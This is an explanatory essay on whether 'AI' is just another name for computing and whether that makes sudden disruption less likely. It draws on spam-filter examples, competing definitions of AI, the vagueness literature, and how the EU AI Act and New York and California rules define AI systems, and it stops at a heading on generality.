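# Is "AI" just another name for computing, and does that make sudden change less likely?

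## The objection and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a research field and, more loosely, of the products that come from it. John McCarthy and three co-authors coined the phrase in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term even then, because the proposal needed one label for a mixed set of problems. People now apply the label to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, match faces and write text.

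Some forecasters expect AI to disrupt work and society abruptly. A common objection runs as follows. Computers have been taking over mental work for as long as there have been computers. They took arithmetic, then bookkeeping, then typesetting, and each time people adjusted. What the newspapers call AI is more of the same, since no line divides it from everything else computers do, and so it will probably arrive the way the rest did, bit by bit. The computer scientist Nick Szabo and the economist Robin Hanson have both held versions of this view. As an argument it has three premises:

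1. "AI" has no boundary that separates it from the rest of computing.
2. Computing has taken over mental work gradually.
3. If a category has a gradual record, whatever belongs to it will probably go on gradually.

Conclusion: sudden disruption from "AI" is unlikely.

Those who make the main reply accept most of this but dispute the third premise. Some systems now called AI take on many tasks, including new ones, without anyone programming them for each, which earlier software could not do. Defenders of the reply, including the blogger Scott Alexander in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021), see this as a difference in kind. In this debate, that phrase means only a difference that makes trends in the older class an unreliable guide to the newer one. If the difference is of that sort, even an accurate record of spreadsheets and payroll programs is of little use in forecasting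 the newer systems.

The first premise is ambiguous, because people who deny that AI has a boundary mean one of two things. *Marking the lines of AI* argues that AI is hard to tell apart from the rest of computer science because it relies on digital computers. On that reading AI is part of computing, which has a long record to project from. Bender instead argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, only to separate systems, each built for its own purpose. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) likewise concludes that the term picks out no clearly bounded class of objects. But a collection of unrelated systems has no record of its own, so an objector who takes the first premise from Bender loses the category that the third premise needs and has to fall back on computing as a whole.

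Defenders of the reply can also use this literature. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) warns that using "AI" as a catchall makes different technologies seem the same and hides, for example, how translation by a large language model differs from older machine translation. If the technologies called "AI" differ that much, their average history is weak evidence about the newest ones.

### One task done three ways

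How much they differ is easiest to see on a single job, such as sorting unwanted mail from wanted mail.

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. In ordinary software, people write the rules for the task themselves. The programmer Paul Graham (2002) recounts in *A Plan for Spam* that he first spent about six months writing spam filters this way. A single rule that threw out every message containing the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, but also 1.2% of the good mail. He found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, the filter threw out more good messages.

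He then turned to machine learning, which means fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of having people write out the rules. Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones and had a program count every word in both piles. Each word gets a value

p = s / (s + 2g)

where s is the number of times the word occurs per spam message and g the number of times it occurs per good message. The 2 is a deliberate bias in favour of good mail. Take an invented case: a word that turns up 200 times in the spam and 5 times in the good mail has s = 0.05 and g = 0.00125, so p is about 0.95. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose values lie furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the fifteen values together to get A, multiplies the fifteen values of 1 − p together to get B, and takes A / (A + B) as the probability of spam. Anything above 0.9 goes to the junk folder.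 Evidence piles up quickly under this formula: two words with values of 0.97 and 0.99 already yield 0.9997.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and threw out no good ones. He was sorting his own mail using counts from his own mail, which is the easiest case, but also how he meant people to use the filter. One of the strongest signs of spam in his counts was "ff0000", the web code for bright red. Graham had written a program to count words, with no rule about red text, and the program learned this sign from the mail.

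A neural network takes the same idea much further. It is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, and each layer multiplies and adds up the results of the one before. Training starts with more or less random numbers. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained this way on very large amounts of text, at first to predict the next fragment of a passage. Graham's filter had one number per word, while the largest version of Llama 2, an LLM that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion numbers, and no one can tell what any one of them is for just by looking at it.

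A user can sort spam with an LLM by asking it to. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) gave several models the task's name, a description and the permitted labels, then ran them on 10,000 text messages, half of them spam. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled 92.75% correctly. It flagged almost no legitimate messages but let through 14.31% of the spam. Adding a few labelled examples to the instruction raised its accuracy to 97.18%. A smaller model, Mixtral, scored highest, at 98.61%, after further training on spam, which is closer to Graham's method.

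Those models are old, but a newer one also has trouble with spam. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 23,100 emails, most of them machine-written variants of real ones, into phishing (mail that tries to trick people out of sensitive information), spam and valid mail. It did very well on phishing, but it recognised just 28.65% of the spam from the subject and body, and even less, 24.74%, when it also had the sender, links and attachment names. Toth and colleagues attribute much of this to the thin line between spam and ordinary advertising. That seems right, and it explains part of Graham's success. In his scheme, each user's own deletions determine what counts as spam, whereas an instruction to "find the spam" doesn't define it.

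So an LLM is not obviously the best spam filter, but the reply depends on its range of uses. GPT-4 had no spam program and no special training for the job in Salman and Basta's test, and the same model, unchanged, will translate the message or draft an answer to it on request. A general-purpose computer has always been able to run a program for any of these tasks, but somebody had to supply each program. A general-purpose learning system is one trained system that takes on many tasks, including new ones, without a separate program for each. Graham's word-counter falls in between. Anyone could train it on two other piles of text, but the result would be another single-purpose sorter. Bender herself distinguishes an algorithm that works on many kinds of training data from the specialised system it produces each time.

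"General" in this definition means many tasks, not all of them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether even humans are truly general. They may be right, but the definition would still hold.

An objector can still answer that an LLM is a program like any other, since a computer runs it. *ai is not software* argues against this with the example of a video meeting. The meeting runs on a computer and depends on software, but if it goes badly, nobody fixes it by editing the code. The comparison shows that running on a computer is not enough to make something ordinary software. It gives no reason to think that things other than ordinary software develop any faster, so the reply has to establish that on other grounds.

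### Three claims that come apart

The objection starts with the claim that the word "AI" is vague, moves to the claim that the technology is not new, and concludes that its effects will not be sudden. People who accept one of these claims often think they have accepted all three.

The term "AI" is vague. Graham asked in 2002 how much of the spam problem one could automate "short of AI", and offered his filter as the answer, but Bender's history counts statistical methods of this type as part of AI research. The filter works the same way under either classification. A vague label also doesn't limit what the things it covers can do. "Weapon of mass destruction" is a loose term, and United States criminal law applies it even to hand grenades. The term also covers the atomic bomb, which was new in 1945 and had immediate effects.

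Video calling, by contrast, is a term everybody understands. The technology was decades old by 2020, when the pandemic moved much of the world's office work onto it within weeks. An old technology can have a sudden effect if circumstances change, for example through a new price, a new law or an emergency. Showing that LLMs continue earlier work in statistics therefore would not show that their effects will come slowly.

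The electric motor was well defined and new, but factory owners took decades to rebuild their plants around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", use electricity as a precedent for slow change. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to them, accepts that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still differ in kind from those before it. The reply has the stronger argument on this point, but it also concedes part of the objection, since showing that AI is new would not show that change will be sudden.

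### Capability, impact and size

"Sudden" is also ambiguous, since it may describe a change in capability, which is what a system can do in tests, or in impact, which is what changes in the economy and society when people use it. GPT-4's 92.75% score measures capability. The model doesn't affect anyone's inbox until a mail company installs it, and the company has little reason to do so if its existing filter is cheaper and misses less.

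Some forecasts are about AI's capability and others are about its impact. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can match people across most mental tasks, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. Transformative AI is defined by its impact. Holden Karnofsky described it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Someone who expects AGI within ten years therefore doesn't necessarily disagree with someone who expects no transformative AI for forty.

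A technology's impact can also change abruptly while its capability improves steadily. Graham estimated that spammers got at best 15 replies per million messages. As an invented example, suppose that a spammer needs one reply per million to cover costs and that everyone uses the same filter. A filter that catches 90% of spam leaves 1.5 replies, and the business survives. At 95% it leaves 0.75, and the business closes. The last five percentage points of improvement have an abrupt effect that the first 90 did not. Graham expected good filters to end spam in roughly this way. More than twenty years later, Toth and colleagues still describe spam and phishing as a significant threat, so the threshold was either further off than he thought or kept moving as spammers adapted.

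The pace of a change also doesn't determine its size. Output that grows by 3% a year never jumps, but after a century it is about nineteen times what it was. The one-line rule about "click" could have removed four fifths of Graham's spam overnight without anyone else noticing. The objection, if it is sound, is only about pace, so someone who accepts all its premises can consistently expect AI to change working life as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did over generations.

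## Whether the word "AI" has a boundary

The document that introduced the term is good evidence for the objection's first premise, that no boundary separates "AI" from the rest of computing. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed seven aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem". Four still sound like AI: getting computers to use language, arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, building machines that improve themselves, and forming abstractions from sensory data. The other three don't. They are how to write programs that make full use of a computer's capacity, how to measure the efficiency of a calculation (which students now learn in ordinary computer science courses), and a guess that creative thinking is competent thinking with some controlled randomness added.

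A conjecture, rather than a common method, connected these topics. The conjecture was that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This sets a goal, and a shared goal doesn't define a distinct group of technologies. Surgeons, chemists and radiologists all work on curing cancer, but their tools have little in common.

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalls how he picked the name. He and Claude Shannon, another of the four proposers, had been collecting papers for a book, and Shannon wanted a modest title with no hint of machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". By his account, the participants came for short stretches, did no real joint work and mostly continued their earlier work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon,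 whose team was one of only two to bring results from working programs, went on calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years. If their name had won, few people would now claim that a boundary separates the field from the rest of computing, since all computing is information processing.

### A line that moves

The proposal also described getting machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". That description goes out of date, because a problem stops being reserved for humans once a machine solves it. This is one source of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it works and is familiar. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, says that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016). Rodney Brooks, an AI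 researcher at MIT, made the same complaint in Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002): "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical."

Prospect lists products that came out of AI research but that hardly anyone still called AI in 2002. They include machines that read handwritten postcodes, the controls in some washing machines, and the fraud detection at nine of the ten biggest American credit-card companies. A*, a route-planning method that finds the shortest path through a network, was a novel AI technique in the 1960s, and Packt's *Always one step ahead* describes it as a commonplace algorithm now.

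The best-known statement of the AI effect, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, misquotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *Adages and Coinages*, Tesler says his actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and so refuse to call anything a machine or an animal can do intelligent. The misquotation is instead about "AI" as a research label, and taken literally it means that nothing anyone has built could count as AI.

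Bob Carpenter, in *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), thinks critics often change what counts as intelligence unfairly. He doubts that anyone in 1974 would have said a person could play chess without being intelligent, yet after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people said that chess was just a game. Some of that revision was reasonable. Before computers, every strong chess player was a person who could also hold a conversation and learn a new game, so skill at chess was a fair sign of wider ability. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that the skill didn't require wider ability and gave people a reason to stop treating it as a mark of intelligence. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that we should marvel at how much machines do without any genuine intelligence.

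Carpenter's complaint is stronger against critics who name their tests in advance. A magazine article from about 2021 listed four things that AI couldn't do. One was to say what a man ate, given that he went to a restaurant, ordered a steak and left a big tip. By 2024 GPT-4 got most such questions right, and Carpenter doubts that a system passing all four would change the critic's mind.

People also apply the term "AI" more broadly when it is in fashion. In 2012 The Christian Science Monitor's *How artificial intelligence is changing our lives* counted the heat and humidity probes in clothes dryers as AI "in a sense". Dahlgren, in *AI is not AI is not AI*, complains that people apply the term to logistic regression in Excel, a standard statistical calculation. Bender notes that during "AI winters", when funders lost interest, researchers kept working on the same practical problems but often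 dropped the name. What counts as AI in a given year therefore depends partly on who is funding research and who is selling products.

All this makes it hard to say what AI's record is. In a single column, Prospect used the same facts to judge AI a flop by the goal of a general theory of intelligence and an outstanding success by the number of tasks that machines had taken over from human minds.

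*Defining AI*, from Stanford's AI100 panel in 2016, describes the AI effect and goes on to conclude that AI doesn't deliver life-changing products out of the blue, and that its technologies improve continually and incrementally. That may be right, but the AI effect is no evidence for it. The effect shows that people get used to things, and they can get used to something that arrived suddenly. This may happen quickly, too. The Christian Science Monitor quotes an estimate that today's astonishing technology will look stale in eighteen months.

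### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Bender argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. This is a stronger claim than saying that its boundary moves, since a moving boundary still exists at any given moment. She thinks general definitions fail because they depend on human intelligence, itself an ill-defined idea, or on some vague likeness to people. The first pocket calculators come close to qualifying if AI is anything that does what only people could do before, but hardly anyone would say that a postcode reader or a chess program qualifies if AI must do everything people can do. Bender also asks what counts as something people can do, and she declines to define "AI". Instead, she describes its uses as the name of a research field, with its own conferences since 1969, as a sales pitch and, in her view, as an ideology.

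Her evidence shows that the things people call AI have little in common, but people may still be able to tell what the word covers. They understand the word "medicine", for example, though it covers antibiotics, plaster casts and psychotherapy. Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix help clarify this in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* by separating three kinds of indeterminacy.

Referential indeterminacy means that people don't consistently use the word for one class of objects. Luccioni and LaCroix give an example from climate policy. In a 2026 interview Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel", and also that anyone who wants a sustainable future should lean into AI. The "AI" that uses the fuel is largely different from the "AI" that might help the climate, because LLMs drive the construction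 of data centres, while the programs most useful for climate modelling and materials science are mostly small predictive ones.

Conceptual indeterminacy means there is no agreed test for what counts. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson defined intelligence as the quality that lets something function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. AI100 takes a similarly broad view and puts even a pocket calculator somewhere on the spectrum of intelligence. Elaine Rich defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people are, at the moment, better at. Her definition excludes the calculator, which is already better than people at arithmetic. Both sides know what a calculator is and how it works, but they disagree about the test for AI.

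The third kind, ontological indeterminacy, means that the things called AI don't share a common nature. A route planner that uses A* and Graham's spam filter are both called AI, but the planner explores a map by following written steps, while the filter counts words.

Luccioni and LaCroix say that the three reinforce one another but that none of them entails the others, and examples from outside computing support this. Jade has clear criteria, since a laboratory can test a stone for jadeite or nephrite, but these are two different minerals. For centuries nobody could have said what makes something water, yet what people drank was mostly one substance. Almost anyone can define a school, but the word refers to a building in "the school burned down" and to its staff in "the school went on strike."

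The lack of a common nature among the things called "AI" causes the most trouble for forecasting. A speaker can make the reference clear by naming the object, and can settle the criteria by stipulating a definition, as laws do. But a definition can't make unlike things behave alike. A precise definition of jade would not give its two minerals the same hardness, and a precise definition of AI would not make the history of postcode readers a guide to LLMs. Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that policy for "AI" will necessarily fail if "AI" isn't a unified class of technologies. That seems too strong, because traffic law works tolerably well for bicycles, lorries and trams.

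### Four definitions and seven systems

How much depends on the choice of test? Four definitions cover most of what people mean.

- **Does what needed human intelligence.** The Encyclopaedia Britannica, as Verdicchio, in *Marking the lines of Artificial Intelligence*, reports, speaks of systems with "the intellectual processes characteristic of humans".
- **Learns from data.** This makes AI the same thing as machine learning.
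- **Acts toward goals.** McCarthy wrote in 2007 that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".
- **Is newly impressive.** This is a looser form of the line that people misattribute to Tesler. It counts whatever machines have only just managed to do.

The table applies each definition to plain versions of seven systems, including a thermostat with a dial, a route planner that searches a stored map, and Graham's spam filter.

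| System | Did what needed human intelligence | Learns from data | Acts toward goals | Newly impressive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
| Route planner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Some do | Yes | No |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| LLM | Yes | Yes | Depends on its use | Yes |

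Linear regression is the least familiar item on the list and perhaps the most awkward. It fits a straight line to data. Suppose that three flats of 50, 70 and 90 square metres sold for 200,000, 280,000 and 330,000 euros. The line that comes closest to all three, in the sense of making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, is

price = 42,500 + 3,250 × area

so the estimate for a flat of 80 square metres is 302,500 euros. Nobody wrote a rule that a square metre adds 3,250 euros. The number came out of the data, exactly as the word values did in Graham's filter. The method dates from the early nineteenth century, so anyone who defines AI as learning from data has to accept that AI is older than the computer.

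The first definition has the opposite fault of covering almost everything. The computer scientist Wolfgang Ertel, whom Verdicchio cites, objects that remembering large amounts of text and doing sums are human intellectual processes too, so every computer would be an AI system. Only the thermostat is in doubt, because watching a fire and adding coal takes attention but not much thought. This definition suits the objection best, because if "AI" means any machine that does mental work, it is another name for computing.

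Under the goal definition, the thermostat counts as AI because it compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off to make them match. The spreadsheet doesn't count, since it only responds to what someone types. The spam filter is hard to place because it acts by moving messages to the junk folder but doesn't check whether this improves the inbox. An LLM that finishes a sentence is similarly hard to place, but one that books a trip, checks the confirmation and tries again after an error is pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

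The answers in the last column depend on the date. A chess engine would have got a "yes" in 1997, and so would the spreadsheet when it first went on sale in 1979. Every system leaves the category as people grow used to it, so AI in this sense can't build up a long record of gradual or sudden change. If a forecaster uses "AI" this way, the claim that it always takes people by surprise is true by definition.

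Small changes of wording also affect what counts as AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Bender quotes, propose three questions for deciding whether something is AI. Does the task take a person creative effort or training? Did the developer specify the behaviour directly, or did it emerge indirectly? Does the system make decisions more or less autonomously, with some flexibility? These are close to the first three definitions, but the second question allows for behaviour that emerges from searching a database as well as from learning, so the route planner and the older chess engines arguably pass a test that they fail in the table. Bender also reports Ali Alkhatib's rival view that defining AI by how it is built misses the point, and that AI is a project to shift authority away from individuals. On his view, a spreadsheet used to decide who gets welfare payments might well count as AI, and a chess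 engine probably wouldn't.

### Borderline cases and clear ones

The premise looks sound so far, since no single test matches everything that people call AI, and reasonable tests disagree about at least six of the seven systems. The usual answer is that some cases are clear even though others are hard to classify. Philosophers have an old puzzle about this. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so if you keep taking grains away, you end up calling a single grain a heap. Similarly, adding one hair to a bald man's head always leaves him bald, so it seems that nobody ever has a full head of hair.

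The same puzzle arises with an LLM such as Llama 2, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers. If we delete one, the model will still translate and draft letters much as before. If we keep deleting them one at a time, we eventually have two left, which is enough for the straight line through the prices of the flats. Nobody can point to the deletion at which the model stopped being an LLM, yet the straight line can't translate a letter.

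Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but hardly any of them conclude that there are no heaps. Some say that truth comes in degrees, so each grain taken away makes "this is a heap" slightly less true. A loss of one part in a million is too small to notice, but a million such losses make the sentence completely false. Others, called supervaluationists, say that a sentence with a vague word is true if it holds on every acceptable way of drawing the line. If we apply this test to the four definitions in the table, an LLM that carries out tasks for its user is AI under all of them, while the thermostat is clearly AI under only one.

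The puzzle also weakens an argument for continuity. AI100 says that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, not in kind. That may be true in the panel's sense of "kind", but a heap differs from a grain only in quantity, and it can bury a car. So a smooth scale from calculators to LLMs doesn't show that the two ends have similar effects, or that trends at one end hold at the other.

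The heap argument only addresses words that are fuzzy along a scale, such as "water" in Carpenter's post, where he asks how many minerals water can contain before it becomes mud. Bender's complaint is mainly that "AI" mixes different kinds of things. Clear heaps of sand are all made of sand, but the clear cases of AI include protein predictors, face matchers and chatbots. The heap argument therefore defends the claim that LLMs are AI, but it gives no reason to expect them to behave like other AI systems.

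### Whether a loose word is good enough

Some writers accept that the word is loose and use it anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people need an agreed term, that "AI" is good enough and that the public already understands it. He had tried "LLM" but had to explain it at the start of every article. People had also begun to write "LMM", for large multimodal model, as models began to handle images. He proposed telling readers who associate "AI" with science fiction that ChatGPT isn't AGI.

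Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison took part of this back. He apologised for the tone of the first post, granted that there are many good arguments against the term and called his choice a personal one. The first post had already quoted one of those arguments, from the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who says that marketers and executives use "AI" because people confuse it with the layperson's meaning, and that investors who vaguely associate the word with godlike machines expect large profits. Krycho, in *Naming Policy*, makes the opposite choice to Willison. He says "large language models" and avoids "AI", which he thinks obscures far more than it illuminates.

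Dahlgren points out that science has many bad names that do no harm. Atoms, for example, can be divided, although their name means "indivisible". The comparison only partly supports Willison, because physicists agree on which things are atoms, whereas people who say "AI" often mean different things. This rarely matters in conversation, where the context usually makes the meaning clear. If a colleague says she asked an AI to shorten her report, people understand that she means a chatbot or a similar writing tool.

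A forecast gives readers less context for working out what "AI" means. One example is the prediction that most companies will depend on AI by 2030. If AI is whatever does work that once needed human intelligence, the prediction came true decades ago, with payroll programs and spreadsheets. If AI is whatever learns from data, a company with a spam filter may already count. If the forecaster means LLMs that carry out whole tasks without supervision, the prediction could easily turn out false. Two people could therefore see the same events and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

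The objection has the same gap, because its conclusion is also a forecast about "AI". Sudden disruption from spreadsheets is unlikely, but the dispute is about LLMs, and the objector can't settle it by pointing out that the word covers both. Both sides can remove the vagueness by naming the system they mean and the effect they expect. The first premise then becomes irrelevant, since a company deciding whether to hand its accounts to an LLM will look at the price and the error rate, and neither depends on what anyone calls the program.

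## How laws separate AI from ordinary software

Journalists can use "AI" loosely, but legislators who regulate it have to make clear to companies which programs a rule covers. Statutes are therefore the most careful attempts to distinguish AI from ordinary software, which is impossible according to the objection's first premise. The European Union has tried several times to define the difference.

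In a 2020 white paper, the European Commission described AI as technologies that "combine data, algorithms and computing power". According to AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, members of ALLAI, a Dutch AI alliance, replied that this applies to any software ever written.

The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), the first draft of the EU's AI Act, used a list of techniques instead. It defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique from an annex and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. Minimize Regret's blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) quotes the annex in full. The annex had three groups. The first was machine learning, and the second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The third, "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation,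 search and optimization methods", had no obvious limit and would have covered both the straight line through the prices of three flats and the route planner.

### From a list to a verb

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has no such list. Its *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce results such as predictions, text or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which came out in draft in February and in final form in July, split the definition into seven elements.

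Most of the seven elements exclude very little software. Every program runs on a machine. The system must have some autonomy, but turning typed input into an output by itself is enough. It "may" adapt after release, so adaptation is not required. Nearly all software has an objective, produces outputs and affects some physical or virtual environment. Only the requirement that the system "infers" is left to separate AI from other software, and the Commission calls this capability an indispensable condition.

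Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, explains what counts as inference. Deriving a model from data counts, as Graham's filter did. Running "rules defined solely by natural persons", as a payroll program does, doesn't. This matches the distinction between machine learning and ordinary software. But the recital also counts systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, which makes the distinction less clear. In an early medical expert system, doctors supplied the rules and the program chained them together to reach a diagnosis from symptoms. A payroll program also applies human rules to new cases, but in shorter chains. The Commission's guidelines give these early expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart.

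### Testing the exclusions on logistic regression

The Commission lists four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer in a narrow way:

- **Mathematical optimisation:** systems that speed up or approximate established calculations, such as weather simulations.
- **Basic data processing:** sorting and filtering a database, ordinary spreadsheets, sales charts.
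- **Classical heuristics:** programs that find good-enough answers with rules of thumb that people wrote.
- **Simple prediction:** for example, forecasting that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

Logistic regression is a hard case for these. It estimates how likely something is to belong to a class, such as spam. It adds up weighted evidence to get a total t, and converts the total into a probability:

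probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The computer chooses the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples. Graham's filter does the same sum in another form, because his formula A / (A + B) turns into the one above if each word's weight is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). For example, two words with values of 0.97 and 0.99 have weights of about 3.48 and 4.60, which add up to about 8.07, and both formulas give 0.9997. But Graham calculated each word's weight from its own counts, while logistic regression fits all the weights together.

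The Commission treats these two similar methods differently. Its textbook example of supervised learning, and so of AI, is a spam detector trained on labelled emails. But it lists linear and logistic regression under its exclusion for mathematical optimisation, because it says they don't go beyond basic data processing. Yet it also says that basic data processing involves no learning or modelling at any stage, while regression fits weights to labelled examples, which is what the Commission calls supervised learning.

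The official guidance also suggests that long-established use may be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This is an example of the AI effect. Spam filters that learn from labelled mail have been in use for more than twenty years, so by that standard they might not count as AI either.

The exclusion can be read more charitably, because it appears under a heading about improving optimisation and its examples are programs that speed up physics simulations or share out satellite bandwidth. Perhaps it covers regression only when it helps with another calculation, and not when it is used to assess people. That would be a sensible rule, but it depends on what the program is for rather than on whether it infers. The choice of reading matters for banks, because the Act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk and lenders have long used logistic regression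 for it. The guidelines don't settle the matter, since they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Chess raises a similar problem. A minimax program looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. The Commission classes such programs as classical heuristics and excludes them from its definition of AI. But it counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, and minimax is a search method. A* is one too, so the route planner could fall on either side of the definition.

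The exclusion for simple prediction has a different flaw, which is that a developer might learn whether a system counts as AI only after testing it. The exclusion applies to any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system uses machine learning. For the three flats, the most basic rule is to predict the average price, 270,000 euros, whatever the size. A neural network that did no better would presumably be excluded too.

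### Why the outer line matters less than it seems

Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law's *EU*, complain that the guidelines "leave plenty of grey". They add that the question largely doesn't matter in practice outside a few narrow categories, because the Act puts its main duties on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and general-purpose models, and the technology behind these will often clearly be AI. The credit scorecard is not clearly AI, but the lawyers are right about where the main duties fall. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

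The drafters could leave the Act's definition of AI vague because they defined narrower categories within it more precisely. This weakens legislation as evidence for the first premise. It also partly rebuts Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that policy for "AI" must fail, since most of the Act's duties don't apply to AI as a whole.

The 2026 amendments follow the same pattern. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the definition of an AI system unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The legislators rewrote a narrower term, "safety component", which helps decide whether an AI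 system inside a product is high-risk. They feared that the old wording covered too much, and made clear that a system meant only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function.

They also added an annex that assigns codes to AI systems by technique, used to approve the bodies that inspect high-risk systems. Expert systems share a code with search and optimisation. Machine learning has separate codes for text, images, sound and structured data, and generative AI has its own. An inspector has to be competent in a particular kind of system, so "AI" was too broad a category for this purpose.

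### Naming the tools that don't count

Some American rules avoid the question of what inference is. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law, as published by American Legal Publishing, applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation, substantially assist or replace human discretion, and are based on "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Because the list includes both statistical modeling and AI, nobody has to decide which of the two a tool uses.

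The law then exempts certain tools, including junk email filters, firewalls, calculators, spreadsheets and databases. Graham's filter is therefore exempt in New York, even though it is a model case of AI under EU rules. Neither classification is a mistake, because the city only wanted to regulate hiring.

A tool on the list may not be exempt, because the law gives the names as examples of tools that don't support decisions and don't materially affect people. Suppose one recruiter records applicants in a spreadsheet, while another has a spreadsheet score them with a regression formula and interviews only the top twenty. The first spreadsheet is clearly exempt. The second uses statistical modelling to produce a score that largely decides who gets an interview, so the law probably applies, although a lawyer could argue that it is exempt because the law names spreadsheets. A 2025 bill in the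 New York State Senate repeats the list with the same ambiguity.

California's privacy regulator addressed this in its rules on automated decision-making, completed in 2025. The rules cover technology, whether or not it is AI, that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, a human decision. They exempt spreadsheets, calculators, databases and similar tools only if these don't replace human decision-making, so the second recruiter's spreadsheet could be covered if nobody reviewed its scores. The Commission's exclusion of spreadsheets is also conditional, but the condition is circular because it requires that the software have no "AI enabled functionalities".

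### Defining the scope by risk

Jonas Schuett (2019), a legal scholar, argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that regulations should not use the term "AI" to define their scope. He says a legal definition should cover all the cases that need regulation and no others, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. In his assessment, existing definitions of AI are flexible but cover too much, miss some dangerous cases and are too vague. For example, defining AI as a system that achieves its goals would include a harmless game-playing program but leave out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians.

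Schuett acknowledges that courts regularly cope with vague words, but he replies that some words are vaguer than others and that "AI" is among the vaguest. Judges asked to define it would face the same problem.

His alternative is to begin with a risk and describe what causes it, using the technique, the application and the capability. None of these is enough alone. A vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects, but they are not equally dangerous. Together, the three can define a rule's scope quite exactly. His example is a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning. In a later version of the paper, he argues that the 2021 proposal already worked largely this way. The term "AI" was an "empty shell", he argues, because the annex of techniques and a second annex of high-risk uses determined what the proposal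 covered.

The approach works least well for systems that have no particular application. Schuett doubts that anyone can define AGI's generality precisely enough for a statute. He suggests regulating more specific capabilities instead, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly.

### Generality and computing power

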